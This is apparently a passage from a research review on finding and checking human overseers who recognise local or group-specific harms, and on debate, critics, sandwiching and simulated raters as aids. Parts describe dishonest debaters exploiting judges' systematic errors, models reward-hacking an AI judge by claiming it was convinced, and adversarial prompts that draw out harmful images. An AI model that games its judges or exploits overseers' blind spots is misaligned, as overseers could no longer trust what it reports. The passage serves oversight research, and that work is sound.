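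Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for the items where a rater's background matters. They analysed four datasets of harmful language, using up to 19 facts about each rater and over 300 features of the text. In two datasets, no fact about the rater had a reliable effect by itself, but some combinations of rater facts and text features did. In one dataset, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another, women seemed to give higher ratings than men to posts containing slurs related to prostitution. They suggest having many women from different backgrounds rate slurs aimed at women, and spending less on items that nobody disputes.

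These patterns may not be stable. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of one dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their method also discards small or uncertain effects, so it may have removed some real differences between groups.

Some labels describe more coherent groups than others. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) examined the ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images that Wang and colleagues later used to study people's reasons. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a score of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12, and Black raters aged 18 to 27 scored 1.39. Latino raters scored 0.99 and East Asian raters 0.98. Only the scores for Black raters overall and for Black raters in the two younger age groups remained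 significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The authors conclude that demographics are a crucial proxy for people's viewpoints, and that narrower groups work better than broad ones. But the differences between individuals were modest. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 0.57 probability of scoring an image higher for personal harm than a randomly chosen white rater, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Agreement within a group also doesn't prove that its members have the relevant knowledge.

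### Why adding more members may not help

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) criticise demographic matching from within standpoint theory. They argue that belonging to a group does not guarantee a standpoint, because a standpoint has to be achieved. They think an outsider can achieve one too, but only by taking part in critical discussion with members of the group.

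Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of a hate speech project that settles disputes by majority vote. A few raters may understand a harm well but lose every vote. Hiring more people from the same demographic group won't help if the new raters have had no opportunity to develop that understanding. The project would still miss the harm, while its managers felt confident that they had included the right people. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, which are more likely to know people with the relevant standpoint.

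The argument is weaker when the knowledge comes just from living somewhere. In Chicago, hiring more people from the same streets probably would have helped. Advocacy groups also have their own positions to defend, and Táíwò's concern about deferring to a group's most advantaged members applies to its leaders too.

Fazelpour and Fleisher are also concerned about what happens after recruitment. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for any part of an AI system's development that unjustifiably excludes or weakens relevant disagreement. This can happen during recruitment, if a company chooses too few people from an affected group. It can also happen during the work itself, if raters work alone and the company then takes a majority vote. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator notices that an AI system's output could reveal private information if someone combined it with other data.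 Her colleagues don't know about the other data, so a vote would discard her warning as an outlier. Disagreement can also be lost when the results are recorded, because a dataset might include only the winning labels, and the people who use it then can't tell which ones were in dispute.

Their word "relevant" matters because they do not think every dissenting opinion should be kept. They suggest asking raters for reasons and giving less weight to those who reason badly or have no evidence. This would help with the privacy warning, because once she had explained it, a colleague could check it. It would help less when an expert says that a gesture is an insult and none of the expert's colleagues can tell whether that is true.

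### Other ways to choose overseers

Calling someone an expert doesn't solve the problem. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 machine learning publications with phrases such as "domain expert" in their titles. Of these, 51 gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or non-expert. One evaluation's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Publications that did give criteria usually defined expertise by degrees, certificates or jobs, and rarely by knowledge gained in other ways. Díaz and Smith mention the Chicago research as an exception. They recommend stating what someone's expertise is based on and how it is supposed to contribute, which would take almost no effort and let readers judge whether the expertise fits the task.

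A person's role in a community can be better evidence than a demographic label. An outreach worker who could not tell local gangs apart would struggle to do her job. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of comments about controversies involving celebrities, recruited 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers who were interested in the subject, instead of hiring crowd workers. The group was not demographically balanced, and people who volunteer because they care about an issue may have stronger opinions about it than others do.

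Nomination by peers uses knowledge that the recruiting organisation lacks. A violence prevention organisation chose the two Chicago experts, and was much better placed to do so than a university. But one contact may nominate friends, or people who are respected and speak well. Asking several people who do not know each other and looking for names that recur would reduce this risk.

Another option is to ask raters what influences their judgment. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 crowd workers rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, then highlighted passages, tagged them with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and explained why. Five also gave interviews.

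The relevant part of a person's identity changed with the text. One Black woman drew on her gender when she read the job advertisement and on her ethnicity when she read about skincare, so no single label would have covered both. She also wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs. An organisation could use this information to avoid giving her cases about disability. Another woman had rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection realised that asking for native English speakers could exclude people who spoke English perfectly well.

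Other answers were less useful. One worker's whole explanation was "Women". Someone else wrote about being unable to afford luxury products but tagged the passage with gender. Some people found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to admit their advantages. The task took 32 minutes on average, a long time for two short texts. The study did not test whether people who described their perspective well also judged better, and people can't report gaps in their knowledge that they don't know about. These accounts are therefore more useful for ruling people out than for showing competence.

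No study seems to compare all these methods on the same material. The most direct method is to test whether people can recognise the harm. This would also admit outsiders who have learned to recognise it, but the organisation would have to mark the test.

### Checking knowledge that the organisation lacks

Paying for overseers who belong to a particular group gives other people a reason to claim membership falsely. Suppose 1,000 people answer a screening question and only 20 belong to the group. If those 20 tell the truth and 5% of the others lie, 49 impostors will get through. They will make up 71% of the people who qualify, even though about 95% of all the answers were honest.

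People sometimes falsely claim to belong to a group. In *Lie for a Dime* (2017), Wessling, Huber and Netzer studied this on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They found that as many as 80% of the people who completed a study there had misrepresented themselves to qualify, and that the problem was worst when researchers wanted a rare group. According to *A call for action on imposter participants*, people also falsely claim lived experience to join groups that advise mental health researchers.

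Questions with known answers can expose some impostors. *From fishing village to atomic town and present* describes an interviewee who raised suspicion by giving generic answers and knowing little about the area. The researchers then began asking people about local health services, travel and jobs. In *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, unfamiliarity with British supermarkets helped identify seven suspected impostors in two online focus groups.

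But an impostor can probably look up any answer that the organisation can. Better questions would use private information. For example, researchers could ask people what they had meant by their old posts, keep the answers secret, and see whether applicants can work them out. They could also include invented slang to catch applicants who bluff. The organisation would need to replace questions as language changed or answers leaked. Even a good test covers only harms that somebody has already identified, and a question about how much a harm matters may have no correct answer.

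An organisation can check for **agreement between independent insiders** without knowing the right answers itself. This works best with open questions. Two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question agree half the time. If they have to write down what a gesture means, and there are 20 equally plausible answers, they agree only 5% of the time. The chance of three such matches in a row is one in 8,000.

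People often make the same wrong assumption when they guess, so their guesses are not random, and the organisation should put the same questions to outsiders for comparison. It also has to make sure the insiders have not talked to each other or consulted the same website. Even then, this method undervalues a person who knows something the other insiders do not, like the evaluator who spotted the privacy risk.

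Track records show how someone performs on real cases, but they take time to build. It takes roughly 35 cases with known outcomes to distinguish an overseer who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. The organisation also has to check a sample of the outputs the overseer passed, or her record won't include the harms she missed. A good record on medical advice is weak evidence that someone can recognise threats.

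General reputation scores are a poor substitute. Kay (2025) gave people pairs of survey statements with opposite meanings. For over 96% of the pairs, Mechanical Turk workers who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other too, while people on two other recruitment platforms usually rejected one if they agreed with the other. Recruiting only workers with high reputations did not solve the problem, and neither did common attention checks.

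An organisation could start with people recommended by several independent contacts and check whether they interpret the same posts in the same way. Those people could help write test items, and the writers of the posts could confirm the answers where possible. Later applicants from any background could then take the test. But if the first group shared a mistake that the writers could not correct, the test would favour applicants who made the same mistake.

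Stricter identity checks would catch more impostors, but they would also deter some of the people the organisation needs. *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research* notes that researchers have to balance fraud prevention against privacy and inclusion. Someone may be unwilling to prove a disability, a sexual orientation or past gang involvement to a company they don't know. A skill test partly avoids this problem, because a former gang member can show that he understands the posts without proving that he was in a gang.

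## Can debate or AI assistance give a generalist the missing knowledge?

Finding people who know a harm, checking that they know it and paying them properly is slow and expensive. Developers train language models on text about more neighbourhoods, religions and illnesses than any one person could read about, so a generalist overseer might be able to learn what she needs from a model. Researchers in scalable oversight have proposed several ways to organise this kind of help, mostly for work that is too long or difficult for a person to check, such as a large computer program. The same methods might help with a post that looks harmless to anyone from out of town.

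### What each method needs from the judge

Task decomposition means splitting a hard question into smaller ones that a person can answer. To decide whether the Chicago writer's post that he was "Jay Smokin" is an insult, an AI system might ask the overseer whether Jay is a person, whether he is dead, whether he belonged to a rival gang, and whether people in Chicago name drugs after dead rivals. It would then combine her answers. She may be able to find a news report of Jay's death, but the question about naming drugs is as hard for her as the original one. Someone also has to suspect that Jay is a person before asking about him.

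AI critics are models that look for faults in another system's output. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which critics helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code but sometimes made up problems. A judge with a critic must still tell real faults from invented ones, but she doesn't have to find the faults herself. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which people train both the main model and its critic, with a critic's comments to help them in both cases. If those people never recognised hand signs as threats, they would have had no reason to reward the critic for mentioning them.

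In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge picks the winner. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, and supporters hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. The judge has to follow the argument and recognise when one side has exposed a flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) discuss recursive debates in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In these, the debaters break a complex problem into simpler ones, so that the judge can settle a small dispute instead of the whole question.

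The judge's limits still matter in a debate. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions human trials in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the requirements for using debate to train AI systems safely.

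### Testing assisted non-experts against experts

To test whether this kind of help works, researchers need to know the right answers. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed, experts supply them. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than most people but worse than an expert, so its ability is sandwiched between theirs. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. They can question it, retrain it or set up a debate, but they cannot consult the experts or read anything the experts have written. The experts judge the results only after the non-experts are satisfied. The researchers then improve the non-experts' method and try again, aiming for one that works on the first attempt. Such a method might also work where no expert can check the answers.

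Bowman and colleagues began with a simpler experiment that used an existing answer key in place of the experts. Ten people each answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Five of them answered exam questions on specialist subjects. The other five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read a story properly. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. The researchers left out the best person in each group because those two had scored so well unaided (84% and 89%) that they probably already had the knowledge the model was supposed to provide.

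*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) later reanalysed these results. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right if their conversation with the model had gone beyond one exchange. This suggests that some of the gain came from a simple strategy of giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. The strategy works when people can tell what they don't know. It would not help a generalist who has misread a hand sign, because she thinks she knows what it means.

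### Using people who know the harm as the experts

Bowman and colleagues define the experts in sandwiching as people who have the skills and knowledge to oversee the task and who make a good-faith effort to do so. This definition doesn't require a degree. For Chicago posts, the experts could be outreach workers and former gang members, and the non-experts could be people like the two social work students.

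The researchers could collect posts whose writers had privately explained what they meant, including many harmless ones. They would check that a model understood the posts better than unaided students but not as well as the local experts. Some students would then judge the posts alone, some after chatting with the model, some after a debate, and some after reading a local expert's explanation. The experts would interpret the same posts without seeing the students' answers, and the researchers would count the missed harms and false alarms in each group.

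Giving some students an expert's explanation would break the rules of sandwiching, but it would show how much of the gap an explanation can close. If students still missed a threat after an expert had explained it, a better-informed model probably wouldn't help them either.

The researchers should also measure how many threats the model recognises alone. If it recognises 60%, and the students also recognise 60% after talking to it, the students may have learned only to accept its answers. In that case they add nothing as overseers.

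Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as the best available. That is harder to justify here, because the Chicago experts sometimes disagreed with each other and a student once understood a post that they had not. The researchers would therefore need to preserve the experts' disagreements. They would also need to ask separately what a post means and how serious it is, because a student who interprets a post correctly but scores it lower than the experts do has not missed a fact.

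### Human judges and debates

Many of debate's early successes came from reading tests in which the debaters had read a story and the judge had not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) both found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. A judge with one adviser can't tell whether there is no evidence on the other side or the adviser is hiding it. In the 2023 experiments, 52% of the mistakes people made with a single adviser involved evidence they failed to get from a dishonest adviser.

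A debate gives the other side a chance to produce that evidence, but the other side may present it poorly. In the same experiments, the honest debater could have made better use of the story in 46% of the cases where judges made mistakes after debates. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held.

Debate has been less useful when the judge can already see all the relevant material. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models in place of human judges. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller in their mathematics, coding and logic tests than in the reading tests. This is mildly encouraging for generalist overseers, whose problem is often a lack of information.

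#### COVID-19 claims

People may also resist information that conflicts with what they believe. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viral particles than surgical masks. After giving a first answer, they questioned either two debaters or a single adviser over three rounds. The debaters and the adviser were all copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the adviser again argued for the right answer half the time.

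Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with an adviser. The adviser did the most damage when it argued for a wrong answer against someone who had started with the right one. Only 49.3% of those judgments were still right at the end. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after advice. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

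People's initial confidence also seems to have mattered. Those who started out wrong switched to the right answer after 61.5% of debates if their confidence was low, 50.0% if it was moderate, and 33.3% if it was strong. An overseer with a sensible but mistaken reading of a gesture may well be confident, so a debate might correct her less often than the overall figures suggest.

#### Unfamiliar science and technology

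In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments of claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in short turns, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. In a weighted vote, judges who reported more confidence counted for more.

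| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, judge then asked about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point improvement for single judges was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the percentages imply that there were only 92 of them. Of these, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing would get about 46 right, so 53 is not clearly better than guessing. These judges also started about 10 points lower than the people who heard from an adviser, perhaps by chance, which left them more room to improve.

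Talking to other people did not add to the benefit of the debate. Accuracy was 63.0% just before the discussions and 62.2% after them. The researchers calculated the voting results afterwards from judgments people had already made. The percentages imply 72 groups, of which weighted voting got 47 right and simple majority voting got 45. That difference is little evidence that the weights mattered.

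Weighting by confidence would help with local harms only if the people who recognised them were much more confident than the people who didn't. If a local expert is 95% confident that a sign is a threat, and two generalists are each 60% confident that it is harmless, the generalists outvote the expert by 120 to 95.

#### When a minority is right

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges, each with instructions that gave it a true or false belief about the topic. After reading a debate, the judges discussed it among themselves. Some panels were copies of one model, while others mixed several models that had been given different demographic profiles.

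| Panel | Correct minority judges who changed sides | Mistaken minority judges who changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, minority judges who were right gave in to the majority more often than those who were wrong. In mixed panels, the pattern reversed. The reversal was clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three. Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Forcing three copies of the same model to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

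The experiment did not test people. If they behave similarly, putting one local expert on a panel of like-minded generalists and asking them to reach a consensus would be a poor way to use the expert's knowledge. The experiment also cannot show whether the mixture of models or the demographic profiles caused the result.

### Help that makes people trust the model

A single adviser who is wrong half the time is easy for debate to outperform. In practice, an overseer will usually have a model that she knows is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of this situation, using two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people speak.

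In the first study, 192 people guessed the answers to four questions each and then questioned GPT-3.5 freely. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model answered three out of every four correctly. Half of the people also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly better than the 69% for people who only had the conversation. The two groups together scored 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

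The arguments did help on the questions that the model got wrong. An overseer's main job is to catch such errors, so this may be the study's most useful result, although the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. They found that people in the conversations often caught the model's errors by getting it to contradict itself. That would not work on a model that was consistently wrong about what a gesture means.

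In the second study, 106 people saw GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions and spent around 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of AI-generated questions to guide their research. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Domain experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful, so better guidance might have helped.

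After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Some of these people earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's answer. A separate group of ten people, who did the research without AI help, also scored 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen the model's answers.

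Both models were much weaker than current ones. A stronger model would provide more knowledge and make fewer errors, but an overseer would then have even more reason to accept any answer it gave.

### Mistakes that a debater can exploit

Average accuracy can also hide a more serious weakness, which is that a system in training may find and exploit the kinds of question its judge reliably gets wrong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. A jury may reduce this risk, but only if its judges don't all share the same bias.

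UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains why even rare mistakes can be dangerous. An overseer might answer 99% of ordinary questions about posts correctly, with nearly all her mistakes concerning hand signs. If a dishonest debater can steer each dispute towards hand signs, the overseer will be wrong about most of the questions she has to answer.

The same post proposes a countermeasure in which one debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose a small class of questions, in this example at most 1% of the ordinary ones, and replace the overseer's answers to them with his own. Alice wins only if her case still holds after these replacements. To show that a post containing a hand sign is harmless, she would therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on how the overseer reads the sign.

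Sometimes there is no such evidence, and Alice would lose even if the post was harmless. In a comment below the post, a reader makes a similar point about a computing problem in which Bob could overwrite every answer that mattered. In another comment, a reader asks how to measure the overseer's error rate on questions whose true answers nobody knows. Matched overseers could provide many of those answers for local harms, but the scheme was meant to work without them.

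Training can also make an overseer's blind spots matter more over time. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when people train a system on their approval, the errors that remain tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the mechanism could apply to harmful posts too. Suppose half of a chatbot's threats use plain words and half use local nicknames. A generalist's feedback could eliminate the plain threats and leave only the ones she doesn't recognize.

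An opponent does seem to make a judge harder to exploit in mathematics. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training models on problems with known answers, using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Without an opponent, models learned tricks such as announcing that the judge was convinced. According to a summary of the paper, training with debate reduced such tricks. An extra turn of debate helped a weakened judge more than a normal one. But a model can work through a mathematical argument from the problem itself, whereas a photograph may not contain the information needed to interpret a gesture.

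Diversity will not help a jury much if most of its members lack the relevant knowledge. Three judges who each had a 24% chance of catching an aggressive post, about the same as the two Chicago students together, would catch only about 15% of such posts by majority vote if their mistakes were independent. The jury would need someone who recognised the harm and enough other members who were willing to listen.

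### Facts, skill and values

Most of these experiments used questions with factual answers that someone could explain in words. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda likewise assumes that people could in principle know the quality of an AI system's output. In Chicago, people disagreed because they lacked facts, lacked the skill to interpret a post, or had different values and stakes.

Debate is best suited to supplying missing facts. If an overseer took the Lil Durk lyric for a statement about a real killing, a debater could quote the song, and she could look it up in seconds. If she did not recognise the faces in a drawing, a debater could name the rappers and show her photographs.

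A debater could also supply some interpretive skill, one case at a time. For example, it could point out earlier messages that the overseer had missed, showing that "let him cook" was mockery. This is harder when the skill is perceptual, because she may follow an explanation of why a compliment is patronising and still not hear it that way.

Debate helps least when people agree on the facts but weigh the risks differently. One debater could tell the Chicago students that overlooking a threat might lead to a death. The other could reply that flagging too many posts would put innocent young people under suspicion. Both would be right, and the verdict would depend on which risk the students cared about more, or on which debater was more persuasive. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues treat contested values and the difficulty of checking expert work as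 separate obstacles to human supervision. Debate mainly addresses the difficulty of checking.

### When no debater mentions the harm

A fact the overseer lacks can help only if somebody brings it up. Language models can supply some knowledge that many outsiders lack. In the study by Li and colleagues, models identified the emotions in strangers' posts better than other people did. But new slang, or a gesture that people seldom describe in writing, may barely appear in a model's training data. And some harms do not yet have a name, as Carmita Wood found.

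Making one debater argue that an output is harmful at least gives it a reason to look for harm. But if the output is the picture of a cat's eye that worried participants in Nigeria, the debater might look for violence or nudity, find none and lose the debate. The overseer could then be more confident that the picture is harmless than if there had been no debate. If a critic is free to agree with the original answer, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, it may say that nothing is wrong.

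### When the judge does not believe the explanation

A debater may raise the right harm and still fail to convince the judge. Elasky and colleagues studied when AI judges make good use of a critic, testing five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model argued and the weaker one judged. Adding a critic improved the judges' verdicts in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted.

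In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic has something to add and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to verify. The experiment had only five pairs, and the two problems occurred together, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

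Overseers of local harms may have trouble checking what a critic tells them. If a critic reports a bug, the judge can work through the program with the input the critic suggests. A generalist has no comparable way to check that a hand sign pointing down insults a gang. If one debater says that it does and the other says that the young man is dancing, she will probably choose the reading that seems more natural to her, relying on the same intuition that misled her before. Longer debate may not help either, since Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' accuracy.

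A debate could still narrow down what the overseer needs to ask. If both sides agree about everything except the meaning of one gesture, she could put that question to someone from the area, who might answer it in a minute. She would have to realise that she needed to ask, unless a routing system, perhaps one based on the AI's own confidence, referred the question for her. This would use a matched overseer's time well, but that person would see only the points the debaters disputed. The Chicago experts often knew the person in a picture, and a debater who didn't would have had no reason to ask about them.

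## Can a model predict what people who know the harm would say?

Matched overseers are scarce, and each can judge only a limited number of cases, so some researchers have tried to predict people's judgments from ratings those people have already given. Two designs from the early 2020s started much of this work. Both used the collection of toxicity ratings from which Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues drew their sample. In the full collection, 17,280 people answered questions about themselves, and five of them rated each of 107,620 comments on a scale from 0 to 4.

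### Predicting the targeted group's rating

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, wanted to find comments that offend the group they target even if most raters see no problem. Their program works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the comment and names the group or groups it might harm.
2. The program finds raters whose answers about themselves place them in one of those groups.
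3. A second model reads the comment along with a description of each of these raters, including their race, politics and experience of toxic content, and predicts the rating that person would give.

The model's predictions of the group's average rating were off by 0.59 points on average, 22% less than the 0.76 for a model that read only the comment. Both did worse on the comments the model was meant to catch, those the group's members had found at least somewhat offensive. Its error there was 0.80, and the comment-only model's was 0.96.

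The first step, identifying the targeted groups, is a weak point. The researchers checked 100 comments by hand and found that the program had named the groups exactly right in 58% and at least partly right in 81%. A third of the groups it missed were racial. An insult that uses a local nickname would probably be even harder to match to the right group.

Some of the improvement may also have come from recognising individual raters. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one person, and most people in the test would have had other ratings in the training data. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues later found that demographic traits helped mainly by identifying individuals. The program might therefore be less accurate for group members whose ratings it had never seen.

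### Choosing a simulated jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer decide whose views count. The developer describes who should fill 12 jury seats, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background. The program randomly picks real raters who fit the descriptions, predicts how toxic each would rate a comment, and averages the 12 predictions. It does this for 100 juries with the same make-up and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. A comment with a verdict of 1 or more counts as toxic. The developer can also see how many juries would have decided otherwise.

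Jury learning's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. When the program was given only the groups a rater belonged to, the error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning how each person had rated other comments. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that rater IDs did not help their own program because its language model made poor use of arbitrary numbers. The ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

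Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to choose juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the original raters' share of non-white members and changed the verdict on about 14% of comments. The choice of jurors therefore matters, but nobody tested whether the new verdicts were better.

Like a majority vote, averaging can hide what a few jurors know. If two of the 12 recognise a threat and rate it 4, while the other ten rate it 0, the average is 0.67 and the comment passes. The developer could give more seats to people likely to recognise the threat, but would first have to realise whom the comment targets. Fleisig and colleagues point out that not everyone choosing a jury will be able to identify the target.

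### Asking a language model about a group

A developer can now skip the special training and ask a language model what a group would think. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 comments and asked what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call each one toxic. They compared the answers with ratings from members of those groups. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. Models were also more accurate than people who guessed what a group would say, even when those people belonged to it.

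The comparison with women's own ratings is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose 70% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman's yes-or-no answer is a poor estimate of that figure because it can only be 0% or 100%. Its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging five women's answers reduces this to about 0.04, and averaging 20 reduces it to about 0.01. A model that answered "50%" for every comment would match the five-woman average on this comment without using any information about women's views.

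Predicting which comments two groups judge differently is a better test of a model's knowledge. Models did this about as well as people when the groups were women and men. When the groups were men and non-binary people, the correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.31 for people guessing about their own group, but below 0.08 for three of the models. Only GPT-5.1, with low or moderate reasoning effort, did about as well as the people. Another model estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find a comment saying "men are trash" toxic, reasoning that the comment did not target them, but 89% found it toxic. In a second dataset, errors tended to be larger for smaller or more narrowly defined groups.

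Describing a rater in more detail doesn't reliably help a model predict their ratings. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, asked five fairly small open models how a person with particular traits would rate a text. Agreement with human raters was usually highest when the prompt mentioned one to three traits, and it fell when the prompt included them all. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no traits. The researchers tried every combination, up to 255 for toxicity, and reported the best, so some of the gains may be due to chance.

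Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, found that giving models a rater's demographics made their predictions worse in five of six tests when the models had no training on the task. The information usually helped models that had learned from people's ratings, though mostly by less than three points out of 100. Their program relies on demographics mainly when its confidence about a text is low. That makes sense for borderline comments but would do little for a threat that the program classifies with high confidence as idle talk about marijuana.

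### Answering as a member of the group

Some researchers instead tell a model to answer as if it belonged to a group. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, for example, describes having a model judge anti-Muslim hate speech first as a Muslim and then as a Catholic. But the model may imitate what outsiders think the group is like.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 people and four models from 2023. It compared the models' answers with what members of 16 groups wrote about themselves, and with what outsiders wrote when imitating those members. On open questions about daily life and politics, when the models answered as non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. When GPT-4 answered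 a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. A likely reason is that online text seldom identifies its author, so a model learns about blind people partly from what sighted people write about them.

The simulated members were also too similar. In 100 answers to a question, the GPT models tended to cover only three of five possible positions. When answering as non-binary people, they often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, while the real participants described a wider range of experiences, including using more than one set of pronouns. Adding simulated members to a panel may therefore mostly repeat one opinion.

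The study did not find that models misportrayed groups in rating tasks such as judging toxicity. However, identity made little difference to the answers in those tasks, so there were few group differences for the models to misportray, and the toxicity task used only three messages. The case against simulated raters is therefore weaker than the case against simulated interviews, but the study does not show that a model would notice when a group sees a harm that others miss.

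*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) did find such failures in four open models that labelled 2,121 sentences as ableist towards autistic people or not. The models recognised words associated with autism but often missed the offence. They accepted sentences that described autism as a deficit or an illness, even after seeing 58 examples that people had labelled as anti-autistic. They also flagged the word "aspie" when autistic people used it to describe themselves. When one writer claimed to be low on the autism scale and therefore "basically normal", human raters saw the insult to autistic people, but one model treated the remark as positive.

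Telling the models that they had scored high on a test of autistic traits did not bring their labels much closer to the human raters' labels, and neither did showing them labels from people with high scores. These models were small, and larger ones may do better, though the newer Gemini model in the disability study had shifted from underestimating ableism to overestimating it. The human labels were also a narrow standard, since they came from two autistic graduate students and left out sentences on which the two could not agree.

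### Multiplying test cases that people wrote

People who know a harm can also write a few test cases and have models write variations of them. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Scale Gap*, call their version Seed2Harvest. An earlier paper, *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), by Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, describes how it works. The researchers began with 1,000 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, the open online challenge in which people used harmless-looking requests to get harmful pictures. They identified seven strategies people had used to write such prompts, such as using a phrase with a double meaning or changing the place. Language models wrote 20 variations of each prompt for each strategy, and a program kept four that differed from one another.

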